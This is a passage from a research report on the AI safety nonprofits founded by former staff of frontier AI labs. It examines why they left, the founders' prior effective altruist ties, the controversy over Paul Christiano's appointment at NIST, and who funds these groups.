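One of these nine people (11%) founded a nonprofit, compared with two of the 17 listed safety and policy staff (12%) who left OpenAI in 2024. The lists aren't strictly comparable, because this one covers people whose departures made the news and includes Silver, Shazeer and Jumper, who weren't known for safety work. Without those three, the share is one in six. Jain's departure might also have gone unnoticed if he hadn't founded something. Still, these figures don't suggest that people who leave DeepMind and Anthropic are unusually reluctant to found nonprofits.

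### Why Benton joined METR

Benton's reasons for leaving Anthropic were similar to Coxon's. He believes that competition makes every frontier lab put too little effort into safety, and that humanity could permanently lose control to AI within a few years. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

Benton chose METR because of his views on what it would take to slow AI development. He thinks that even holding progress at its present pace would help, and that engineers could build the technical means to do it. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves together might break antitrust law, and there isn't enough political will to change that. He doubts that the political will can emerge while outsiders can't see what the most advanced models are doing. A company could lose control of its AI without the public ever learning of it.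 Benton wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that companies have more reason to deal with the risks.

The least certain part of this argument is that better information will create political will, since governments can know about a danger and still not act. But the argument does explain why he would want an organisation with inspectors and access. Coxon reached a huge audience without any organisation behind him. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after his post, but such attention can't establish whether a company's claims about its models are true.

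Benton doesn't discuss founding his own organisation. He had less need to than Paul Christiano did in 2021, because METR already had staff and working relationships with the labs that a new evaluator would have taken years to build.

### Why have more nonprofits come from OpenAI?

The strict count, which treats METR and ARC as one case and leaves out Resolution, gives three nonprofits from OpenAI, one from DeepMind and none from Anthropic. Chance could easily produce a gap like this. Suppose that each of the four was equally likely to come from any of the three labs. The probability that a particular lab would supply at least three of them is

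4 × (1/3)³ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁴ = 1/9.

Any of the three labs could have come first, so the probability of a result this lopsided is three times that, or one in three.

The result for the full table is less stable because it depends on which lab Resolution is counted under. If it counts for DeepMind, Irving's more recent lab, OpenAI has four of the six. If all three labs had equal chances, the probability that some lab would have at least four is about 30%. If Resolution counts for OpenAI instead, OpenAI has five, and the probability that some lab would have at least five is about 5%. But this calculation overstates the evidence for a real difference because it treats ARC and METR as independent, which they weren't. The labs also differ in age and size, and their chances were never equal.

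Anthropic's age could explain most of its absence from the table. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and ARC, the first nonprofit in the table, appeared a little more than five years later. Anthropic was founded in 2021, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, so it has only recently passed that age. When OpenAI was Anthropic's current age, its former staff had founded one of the nonprofits in the table, compared with none for Anthropic's.

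Age can't explain the number of founders from DeepMind, which started in 2010 and is the oldest of the three labs. A larger lab should have more former employees and so more founders, but any explanation based on size is conjecture for now because the labs don't publish how many safety and policy staff have left.

Only the AI Futures Project clearly came out of OpenAI's crisis in 2024, so the lack of a similar crisis at the other two labs explains less than it might seem to. Christiano and Beth Barnes had left OpenAI well before the crisis, and Miles Brundage, who left afterwards, did not resign in protest. DeepMind has now had its own crisis over military work, and its leadership changed in August 2026, when Hassabis became chairman and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over. No nonprofit is known to have come from the protests yet, but it is early. The AI Futures Project probably took about six months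 to form after Daniel Kokotajlo resigned, and by late November Turner had been gone for about five months and Coxon for less than three.

Another possible explanation is that many safety staff at Anthropic choose to stay, though some of them are not content. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with Coxon and said that Anthropic had no plan yet. Benton, whom Hubinger used to manage, writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. They fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

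Anthropic has also attracted people who might otherwise have worked at nonprofits. Jan Leike and John Schulman joined from OpenAI in 2024. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes his move from the grantmaker to a job helping design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. These cases make it plausible that Anthropic keeps or attracts potential founders, even ones who are frightened of AI, but they don't show how many of its staff would have founded something elsewhere.

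Money might also lead people to delay leaving, since anyone who plans to live on a nonprofit salary has a reason to wait until they have stock they can sell. Anthropic's staff could not sell their shares on a public market until the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. New employees also had to stay for six months before any of their stock vested, and Coxon left after four months with none.

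But OpenAI was also private in November 2026, and its former staff still founded nonprofits. Kokotajlo was even prepared to lose his equity. Google's shares have traded publicly since 2004, so difficulty selling them can't explain why former DeepMind staff have founded so few. The explanation remains conjecture for Anthropic. If unsaleable shares were an important obstacle, its former staff should begin to found nonprofits once they can sell.

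The option of founding a for-profit company doesn't clearly distinguish the labs. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within four months of its launch. Singh reports that fewer than 35% of the 29 new research companies counted by The Economist had released a commercial product, so investors will fund companies that have nothing to sell yet. Prominent researchers therefore have less reason to look for donors, but this applies to people leaving OpenAI as much as to those leaving DeepMind, and former OpenAI employees founded two of the best-funded of these companies.

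## Did the founders have effective altruist ties before they joined a lab?

Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano worked with effective altruist or rationalist organisations before they joined OpenAI. Miles Brundage and Beth Barnes also had earlier ties, if a university institute on existential risk and a student society on the long-run future count. Rishub Jain, who founded Sampura straight after leaving DeepMind, has no known ties from before he worked there.

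"Effective altruist" can mean several things, so it helps to apply three tests. Founders meet the work test if they had a job or a leading role in an EA or rationalist organisation before their first lab job. Lighter involvement, such as forum posts, student groups or donations, also counts under the participation test. Founders meet the self-description test if they say they belong to the movement. The same person can meet one test and not another, since a researcher may work at an institute that effective altruists fund and still reject their ideas. A committed member may only have given money privately, which leaves no public trace, so "none found" doesn't mean that a founder had no tie.

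### Kokotajlo and Christiano at AI Impacts

Kokotajlo's ties are the clearest. He left a philosophy doctorate to work at AI Impacts, then moved to the Center on Long-Term Risk and then to OpenAI, according to his biography on the AI Futures Project blog. AI Impacts is a small group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, and its founder, Katja Grace, has long been part of the rationalist community. The Center on Long-Term Risk grew out of effective altruism and studies how AI could lead to suffering on a vast scale. Kokotajlo would pass the work test on either job alone. He also published a forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the year before OpenAI hired him.

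Christiano worked with Grace on AI Impacts during his doctorate at Berkeley. They wanted to compare computers with brains to help predict when machines might match people. Engineers usually rate a supercomputer by how many calculations it performs each second, but a brain's speed may depend more on how quickly signals pass between its parts. They therefore used traversed edges per second, the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow each second. By this measure, they estimated in 2015 that the brain might be as much as 30 times faster than the best supercomputer.

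Around the end of his doctorate, Christiano also ran a donor lottery, an idea he took from the researcher Carl Shulman. Donors pool their money, and a random draw picks one of them to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution, so someone who puts $1,000 into a $50,000 pool has a 2% chance of directing the whole $50,000. On average they direct $1,000, the same as if they had given alone, but only the winner has to research charities, and the winner has enough money to make careful research worthwhile. Christiano's pool raised nearly $50,000 for a single charity. Running the lottery is strong evidence that he took part in effective altruism, because few people outside the movement would go to such trouble over how to give.

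Christiano also had close ties to Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017), which explains a grant to the lab, discloses that he was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. But Christiano was already at OpenAI by then, and the disclosure doesn't say when either arrangement began, so it doesn't show that he had these ties before he joined.

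The main doubt about Christiano is whether his collaboration on AI Impacts counts as work. He was a student at the time, and it is unclear whether he ever held a paid post there. If the work test required a job, he would pass only the participation test.

### Brundage and Barnes

Brundage is a borderline case. Before he joined OpenAI, he was a research fellow at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from the think tank Center for a New American Security. FHI, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, one of effective altruism's main causes. Open Philanthropy funded it and counted it as part of the "risk-focused AI community". But FHI was a university institute, and its fellows needed academic qualifications but didn't have to hold EA beliefs.

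Brundage is the only one of the five known to have said whether he belongs to the effective altruism movement. When he left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that he had "lots of connections" to the EA community, which he attributed to the historical ties between effective altruism, AI safety and AI policy. But he also called himself a vocal critic of the community and said he didn't identify as "an EA". He had a motive to say this, since he expected people to use his connections to dismiss his work, but his openness about them makes the denial more believable than a claim to have had nothing to do with the movement.

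As an example of his disagreements, Brundage said he had argued to effective altruists a few years earlier that forecasting when AI would reach certain abilities wasn't necessarily the best use of their time, because many of the right policies didn't depend on the exact date. He later changed his mind because he concluded that most policymakers wouldn't act unless they thought the matter was urgent. He had evidently taken part in the community's debates, though he doesn't say whether he started before he joined OpenAI.

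Barnes founded a student society called Future of Sentience (FuSe) while studying computer science at Cambridge. According to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the society focused on improving the long-run future. That concern is central to longtermism, a view closely associated with effective altruism, but CSER doesn't call FuSe an effective altruist group, and its members may just have been students with similar interests. Because FuSe was a student group, it could count only toward the participation test, and even that is doubtful.

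Barnes has also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, but only later in her career. In one comment she describes herself as "socially very close" to Redwood Research, which later partnered with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. In another she mentions bad experiences at DeepMind that seemed connected to her not having a PhD, though she says weak research ability could also explain them. The second comment makes it more likely, though not certain, that she had a regular post at DeepMind. FuSe came before her lab career whichever lab counts as her first employer.

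### Jain's links to the field came later

Jain lists AlphaFold, robot football, game-playing programs and a talking robot for children on his personal website, but nothing connected with effective altruism. This is weak evidence that he had no such ties, since an engineer's list of projects and papers would rarely include a student society or a donation.

For Rishub Jain, the links that can be dated came after he joined DeepMind. In *Human-AI complementarity for identifying harm*, a funding request from spring 2026, he writes that he had been there for about seven years, so he joined in about 2019. He had spent roughly two of those years on overseeing AI systems. In December 2024, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues presented their approach in *Human-AI Complementarity* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers that is closely linked to LessWrong. From autumn 2025 he also led projects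 for SPAR, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. SPAR gave the autumn project $16,000 and the spring one $20,000, and by spring his team had grown to 25 advisers and mentees.

All of this happened at least five years after he joined the lab. One of his co-authors on the 2024 post was Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher. Shah had once run effective altruism groups at Berkeley and the University of Washington, according to his forum profile. Jain may therefore have met people from the movement through his job.

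Geoffrey Irving of Resolution, Joshua Jacob of Sampura, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project remain unclassified. The count that follows lists them as unknown rather than as founders without earlier ties.

### How many had earlier ties?

| Founder | Work or leadership before the lab | Lighter participation before the lab | Own statement about belonging |
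|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI Impacts, Center on Long-Term Risk | Covered by his work | None found |
| Christiano | AI Impacts | Donor lottery | None found |
| Brundage | FHI (doubtful) | FHI (doubtful) | Says he isn't "an EA" |
| Barnes | None found | FuSe (doubtful) | None found |
| Jain | None found | None found | None found |

The share with an earlier tie depends on the test and on whether FHI and FuSe count.

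| Test | Without FHI and FuSe | With FHI and FuSe |
|---|---|---|
| Work or leadership | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 3 ÷ 5 = 60% |
| Any participation | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% | 4 ÷ 5 = 80% |

Relaxing the test alone does not change the figure, because Kokotajlo and Christiano pass both versions and no other founder passes either version without counting an organisation that may not belong to the movement. The figure depends on which organisations count as part of the movement. Requiring a paid job would lower the strictest figure to 20%, since only Kokotajlo would still pass.

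The strict count of nonprofits treats METR and ARC as one case, which leaves four cases. Two of the four (50%) have a founder with an undisputed tie. Counting FHI as a tie raises the number to three (75%). Counting FuSe as well does not change the number, because the combined METR and ARC case already has a tie through Christiano.

Including founders whose earlier ties are unknown widens these ranges. With Irving included, the lowest of the four shares in the table could be from two in six (33%) to three in six (50%), and the highest from four in six (67%) to five in six (83%). With Ladish and Huang also included, the lowest could be from 25% to 63%, and the highest from 50% to 88%. So "most founders had earlier EA ties" is a fair reading of the evidence only if existential-risk research counts as part of the movement.

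Ahmed and colleagues (2024) draw the boundary that widely in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four activities that hold it together: building the community through web forums and career advice, forecasting AI, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. On this view, FHI clearly belongs to the community and FuSe probably does too, which favours the 80% figure.

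This boundary is so wide that it includes Brundage, who criticises the movement and rejects its name. He can share the community's methods and contacts without sharing all its values, but the count doesn't distinguish him from people who do share them all. The paper also comes from a critical body of work. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* that Ahmed and others discussed on the Tech Policy Press podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. That is no reason to reject its description of the community, but the researchers set out to explain how the community maintains itself, so they had less reason to look for people at its edge who disagree with it.

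### How effective altruists came to the labs

Effective altruists and frontier labs had close ties before any of the six nonprofits existed. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research.

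OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger partnership instead. It expected the partnership to be worth more than the work the money would pay for. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years or so, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that worked only on reducing risk. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Karnofsky telling an interviewer years later that the board seat was meant to let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time.

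Open Philanthropy's aims included improving career options for leading thinkers interested in safety research and strengthening the connections between OpenAI and groups such as FHI. Brundage's move from FHI to OpenAI in 2018 was the kind of path it hoped to make easier. Nothing shows that the grant led to his move, and he had been excited about OpenAI since its announcement in 2015, when he stayed up all night writing down his thoughts.

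The grant also formalised existing personal ties. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, was another of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky and Christiano. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, whose $124 million first funding round included Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. His investment shows that the overlap continued at a new lab, though it can't explain the ties of the five nonprofit founders, none of whom came from Anthropic.

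Career advice was another route from effective altruism to the labs. In February 2019, on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, three of its policy staff recorded *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances* for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. The episode introduced lab employees to listeners looking for high-impact work. Listeners heard about the risks of joining a lab as well as the appeal, because the hosts and guests also discussed how OpenAI might make things worse.

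*The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed a model policy role at OpenAI and said it could do good in two ways, through direct impact on an important cause and by building "career capital", meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that a person can use in later jobs. A single advertisement can't explain why the five founders joined labs, but it shows that part of the effective altruism movement sees a lab job as useful preparation for other work.

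Amanda Askell, one of the three podcast guests, writes on her website that she has been involved in effective altruism since around 2010. She worked on OpenAI's policy team and then moved to Anthropic. Shah led his two student groups before he joined DeepMind. Both had ties to the movement before they joined a lab, but neither has founded one of the nonprofits in the table.

Ahmed and colleagues open their paper with an imagined student who joins a student organisation, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future, and decides to work on AI risk. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models, while still reading the forums in her spare time. Barnes's move from a society on the long-run future to the labs closely resembles this path. But the student is only an illustration, and the paper's opening gives no count of how many lab employees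 took the same path.

### A stage in a career, or a change of direction?

The founders' earlier ties suggest that they were already committed to reducing AI risk when they joined a lab, and that they continued the same work elsewhere after some years there. Their employers alone could suggest instead that the labs made them worry about AI. Kokotajlo's career best fits the pattern of earlier commitment. He worked at nonprofits before and after his time at OpenAI, and forecast AI's progress throughout.

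His concern about AI came from the earlier circle, but he resigned because what he saw inside OpenAI made him lose confidence that the company would act responsibly around the arrival of AGI. It would have been much harder to judge OpenAI's leaders from the Center on Long-Term Risk.

Brundage's case is similar in that his aim came before OpenAI. In 2024 he wrote that he had decided around 12 years earlier, before OpenAI existed, to devote his life to something close to its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. But he stayed at OpenAI for more than six years in what he called his dream job, and considered several kinds of work before settling on a new nonprofit, so it seems unlikely that he joined as a planned step towards founding one.

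Christiano had thought about AI forecasting and how to donate effectively before he joined OpenAI, and he remained interested in alignment afterwards. OpenAI gave him experience with real models and colleagues who could build them. Working there probably affected what he thought was worth doing more than whether he cared about the problem. Barnes's society also suggests that she was interested in the long-run future before she joined a lab, though it explains little about how she came to work on testing models.

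Jain's career is the best evidence that a lab can turn someone towards safety work. His known projects before 2023 had nothing to do with the risks of advanced AI. He and Jacob say in their launch post, *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*, that they pioneered their research agenda over several years. They left DeepMind to pursue it on a scale they thought they couldn't reach inside a larger lab. Their research idea and at least some of their related contacts came from DeepMind. One case can't show how common this is, and an earlier tie that hasn't been found, such as a student group or a donation, could weaken it.

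Even a firm figure of 80% wouldn't show that people with earlier EA ties are more likely than their colleagues to found nonprofits. That depends on how common such ties are among the labs' safety and policy staff. Suppose that half of those staff had one. If five founders came from among them at random, the probability that at least four would have a tie is

5 × (1/2)⁵ + (1/2)⁵ = 6/32,

or about 19%, which is hardly surprising. If only a fifth of the staff had such ties, the probability would be

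5 × (0.2)⁴ × 0.8 + (0.2)⁵ = 0.00672,

or less than 1%, and chance would be a poor explanation. The labs don't publish this share, and staff surveys would have to deal with the same disputes about who counts as an effective altruist. The calculation is also generous to the evidence, because Barnes joined Christiano's organisation, so the five cases aren't independent.

Both accounts can be true of the same person, who may get the cause and first contacts from effective altruism and the technical knowledge and reason to leave from a lab. The accounts differ most on founders without earlier EA ties, like Jain. More of them should appear as more people leave the labs if the labs themselves turn many employees towards safety work, but they should remain unusual if the labs are mainly a stage in an EA career.

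### The dispute over Christiano's appointment at NIST

Christiano's ties became a public controversy in March 2024, when he was expected to get a senior post at the US government's new AI Safety Institute, part of the federal measurement and standards agency NIST. Staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over the appointment, according to VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher*. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity.

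The way he was chosen also reportedly caused anger. One source claimed that officials had rushed Christiano through hiring without staff knowing, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly chose him. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties had already criticised NIST's lack of transparency about planned research grants, including a possible one to RAND, which also has ties to effective altruism. Any outsider hired in the same way might therefore have caused some of the same anger.

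The evidence for the revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources who it said had direct knowledge of the situation. It didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to resign, and it named none of those people. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director hadn't replied to its requests for comment when the article appeared. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which reproduces a later news report, calls the VentureBeat story controversial and attributes the opposition to Christiano's supposed "doomer" views. That is a slightly different complaint, because someone can expect AI to be very dangerous without being an effective altruist.

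Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for the tasks that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the institute, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Christiano's degrees are in mathematics and computer science, so Kaushik presumably meant that Christiano knew how to test AI models for such dangers.

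Kaushik also sympathized with the scientists and understood why they were apprehensive. He told VentureBeat that NIST's research had always been methodical and well grounded, and that the agency was now trying to set up tests for hypothetical risks from general-purpose models. If the appointment drove away some of NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would weigh that loss and reconsider.

This concern about method is more serious than the objection to Christiano's associations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk have built an intellectual world of their own outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths. A measurement agency has good reason to ask whether such a field tests its claims strictly enough. To find out, it would need to look at the person's work, since a past project with AI Impacts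 reveals little about how someone would run an evaluation.

The agency could look at Christiano's record. While he was running ARC, its tests of GPT-4 reached a reassuring conclusion. The tests would have been an obvious opportunity to exaggerate dangers if his beliefs had led him to do so. One such result doesn't rule out bias, but it is more relevant to his objectivity than any social circle he belonged to.

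The government appointed him in April 2024. The announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announces expansion*, emphasised his research and management at OpenAI and his role in launching METR's evaluations. Officials described the institute's new leaders as "the best in their fields". These qualifications showed that he could do the job, but not that he would be impartial, which was the anonymous staff's reported concern.

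Six months later Brundage wrote that he expected people to "pigeon-hole" him whatever he did, either for his connections to effective altruism or for his years in industry. He planned to work with people with a range of views on AI's risks, and hoped this would show anyone paying close attention that the label was unfair.

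## Who funds and governs these nonprofits?

Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has backed at least five of the six nonprofits. Resolution's donors are not known, but SFF repeatedly funded Timaeus before it merged into Resolution. The two grantmakers look less dominant by dollar amount, because the largest known grant to any of the six went to METR through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED.

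| Organisation | Funder | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Open Philanthropy | $265,000 | March 2022 |
| ARC | FTX Foundation | $1.25 million, later returned | 2022 |
| ARC | Open Philanthropy | $1.25 million over two years | November 2022 |
| ARC | SFF | $197,000 | 2024 |
| METR | SFF | $204,000 | 2024 |
| METR | Audacious Project | About $17 million | October 2024 |
| METR | SFF | $548,000, including $428,000 in matching funds | 2025 |
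| AI Futures Project | SFF | $505,000 | 2024 |
| AI Futures Project | SFF | $2,035,000, including $500,000 in matching funds | 2025 |
| AI Futures Project | One major individual donor | Not known | Not known |
| AVERI | Coefficient Giving and others | $7.5 million of a planned $13 million | By January 2026 |
| Sampura | Coefficient Giving, perhaps others | $6.5 million, plus $4.2 million pledged | By August 2026 |
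| Resolution | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Timaeus, before the merger | SFF | $426,000, $343,000 and $276,000 | 2023, 2024 and 2025 |

The SFF figures are recommendations to Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the grants. He occasionally drops one that proves too difficult to complete.

### ARC's first donors and the FTX grant

ARC's early grants on record all came from funders close to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* lists two grants, both for general support, which ARC could spend as it chose. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) dates the larger one to November 2022. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had previously been one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

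In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then one of effective altruism's biggest donors. When FTX went bankrupt that November, ARC decided that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) promised to set the grant aside until ARC could return it responsibly. By 2024, ARC had paid the money, less legal and administrative costs, to the bankruptcy estate.

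ARC called this a fairly easy decision because it still had most of the grant and other supporters were willing to cover the shortfall. It thought the question was harder for charities that had already spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started.

Open Philanthropy's second grant to ARC came in the month of FTX's bankruptcy and matched the $1.25 million in FTX money that ARC had decided to return. It may have been a replacement, but neither organisation says so, and the match could be a coincidence because $1.25 million is a fairly round figure. Before that grant, FTX had supplied about 83% of ARC's recorded grants for 2022 ($1.25 million of $1.515 million). Relying on donors from one movement had therefore exposed ARC to a scandal, though it also had other supporters to turn to.

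Open Philanthropy supplied 88% of the $1.712 million in recorded grants that ARC kept. Its share of ARC's total income is unknown, because ARC's other supporters are not on record. If they gave $2 million, Open Philanthropy's share would be 41%.

### Has METR's funding broadened?

METR began as a team inside ARC and at first depended on ARC's donors. In October 2024, the Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR's share was more than 80 times what SFF recommended for it that year.

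The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. They don't specialise in AI. The project's other recipients in 2024 included a forensic anthropology team in Argentina and a fund for cutting methane emissions. METR doesn't say which donors paid for Canary, so some of the $17 million could still have come from people with links to effective altruism.

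METR now names 17 sources of donations, counting the individuals from the trading firm Jane Street as one. Three have clear ties to effective altruism or the circle around it: SFF, Longview Philanthropy and the German organisation Effektiv Spenden. The others include long-established American foundations such as Pew and Packard, several technology entrepreneurs, and the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, but the list is incomplete and ends with "many others". METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

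METR has a broader funding base than it did inside ARC, but one of its 17 sources provided about $17 million, and some of the others may have given very little. If METR has grown to match the Audacious grant, it could struggle to replace that money with smaller gifts.

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model use, which it relies on for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Brundage writes that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI similar credits. The value of this support is not public, so the totals here exclude it.

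### AVERI and Sampura's first money

AVERI did not start outside the usual grantmakers, but it didn't rely on them alone. Fortune names eight donors:

- one grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, Coefficient Giving
- three other philanthropic or nonprofit organisations: Halcyon Futures, Fathom and the Good Forever Foundation
- two individuals, Geoff Ralston and Craig Falls
- two businesses, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company

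Current and former lab employees below executive level have also donated, whereas METR refuses donations from frontier lab employees. Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, supports both organisations, giving them a shared donor outside the main AI safety grantmakers.

The AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, has a commercial interest in AVERI's work. Brundage told Fortune that the company sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it writes.

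No donor supplies most of AVERI's funding, so Coefficient Giving must have given less than $3.75 million of the first $7.5 million. Its share could be from a few per cent to almost half. AVERI planned to spend $13 million on 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year including all other costs. At that rate, $7.5 million would last a full team about 14 months. Brundage named only six colleagues at the launch, so the money should have lasted longer.

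Coefficient Giving had more influence on how Sampura began. Rishub Jain first asked it for a small grant to cover research expenses. Coefficient Giving "encouraged him to come back with a more ambitious proposal", according to Jake Mendel, a program officer there, quoted by NDTV Profit. Few experienced scientists do independent safety research, and the grantmaker wanted more of them to do it for that reason. Jain had been thinking of working alone, so the grantmaker probably helped turn a research project into an organisation.

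Coefficient Giving agreed to fund Sampura's work for 18 months. The amount is not public, so the grant may have supplied all or only part of the $6.5 million Sampura has raised so far. If donors also pay what they have pledged, the total will be $10.7 million.

### How SFF chooses its grants

The AI Futures Project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and one individual whom it doesn't name. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $2,035,000 for the AI Futures Project, the largest recommendation in a round that supported more than 80 projects.

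The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) normally guarantees a full review only to applicants that have won a Speculation Grant. These early grants are approved by "speculators", who are chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. SFF says over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. A panel of outside "recommenders" then estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and software divides the budget based on those estimates. SFF calls this the S-Process, short for Simulation Process.

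For example, a recommender might value the first dollar for group A at 10 points, and each further dollar at steadily less, reaching zero once A has $100,000. For group B, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $60,000. The software gives the first $40,000 to A, because until then another dollar for A is worth more than the first dollar for B. After that, the value of another dollar falls at the same rate for both groups, so the software splits the rest equally. If the budget is $60,000, A gets $50,000 and B gets $10,000.

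Tallinn sets similar values for the recommenders themselves, so those he trusts more direct more of his money. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates, and he can adjust the final amounts.

One enthusiastic recommender can win money for a group that the others would reject, because SFF doesn't decide grants by majority vote. SFF intends this, and it warns readers not to treat its grants as the panel's average opinion. Since 2024 it has also included a simulated recommender that averages the real ones, but this controls only a small part of the budget.

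The AI Futures Project's grants show how much a nonprofit's funding can depend on who evaluates it. SFF's 2024 round had a main panel of six recommenders and two panels of three, one for projects on freedom and one for projects on fairness. The freedom panel supplied $352,000 of the project's $505,000, while the main panel supplied only $71,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). A year later the main panel supplied $1.53 million, about three-quarters of the project's total. The success of *AI 2027* in the meantime may explain the change, but the panel's membership had also changed and SFF had more money to give.

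Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, was one of the six main recommenders in SFF's 2024 round. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the results of his own grant programme, he describes himself as part of the AI Futures Project, but it is unclear whether he had joined by the time of the round. The rules of an earlier round allowed recommenders with a conflict of interest to answer questions about an applicant but not to fund it. The main panel also gave the project little in 2024, so there is no good evidence that he favoured it.

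The 2025 main panel included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had once done research there. This is a weaker tie, and nothing shows that it affected the grant, but in a field this small, SFF will struggle to find expert judges who don't know the applicants.

SFF has begun to push its grantees to find other donors. In 2025 it made part of its money conditional on outside donations, and its software favoured applicants who accepted such terms. METR had to raise $428,000 elsewhere by 30 September 2026 to receive its full $548,000, of which only $120,000 was guaranteed. The AI Futures Project had accepted conditions on only a quarter of its larger grant.

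Several people advise on these grants, but Tallinn provides the money. He also sets priorities for each round and helps choose who approves the first payments. In late 2023 the Future of Life Institute funded grants alongside him (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), but in 2024 and 2025 he was the only funder. An organisation that lost his confidence might not lose its grant immediately, but it would be in a difficult position.

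### Tallinn's investments in the labs

Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, invested in the same round. The wealth behind the two main AI safety grantmakers therefore depends to some extent on Anthropic, which their grantees test and criticise.

The share of Tallinn's giving that comes from these investments is not public, so outsiders can't work out how much of an SFF grant began as profit from a lab. He was already rich from Skype before he made either investment, so it would be wrong to call all SFF grants lab money, but they aren't fully separate from the labs.

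METR's rule on donations shows how hard it is to decide which donors' money to refuse. METR turns down gifts from Anthropic employees but accepts money from one of the company's early investors through SFF. There is a reason to treat them differently, since only employees take instructions from the company. But both may gain if Anthropic's shares rise, and an early investor could gain far more.

In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which has more than $10 million for independent research. Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences also contributed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. All three also support METR, but that doesn't mean METR received any of the companies' contributions to the fund.

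### How much came from the two grantmakers?

About $36 million in funding can be traced to the five nonprofits with known amounts. This total assumes that they earned all their matching funds, and it excludes Sampura's pledges, the grant that ARC returned, and Timaeus.

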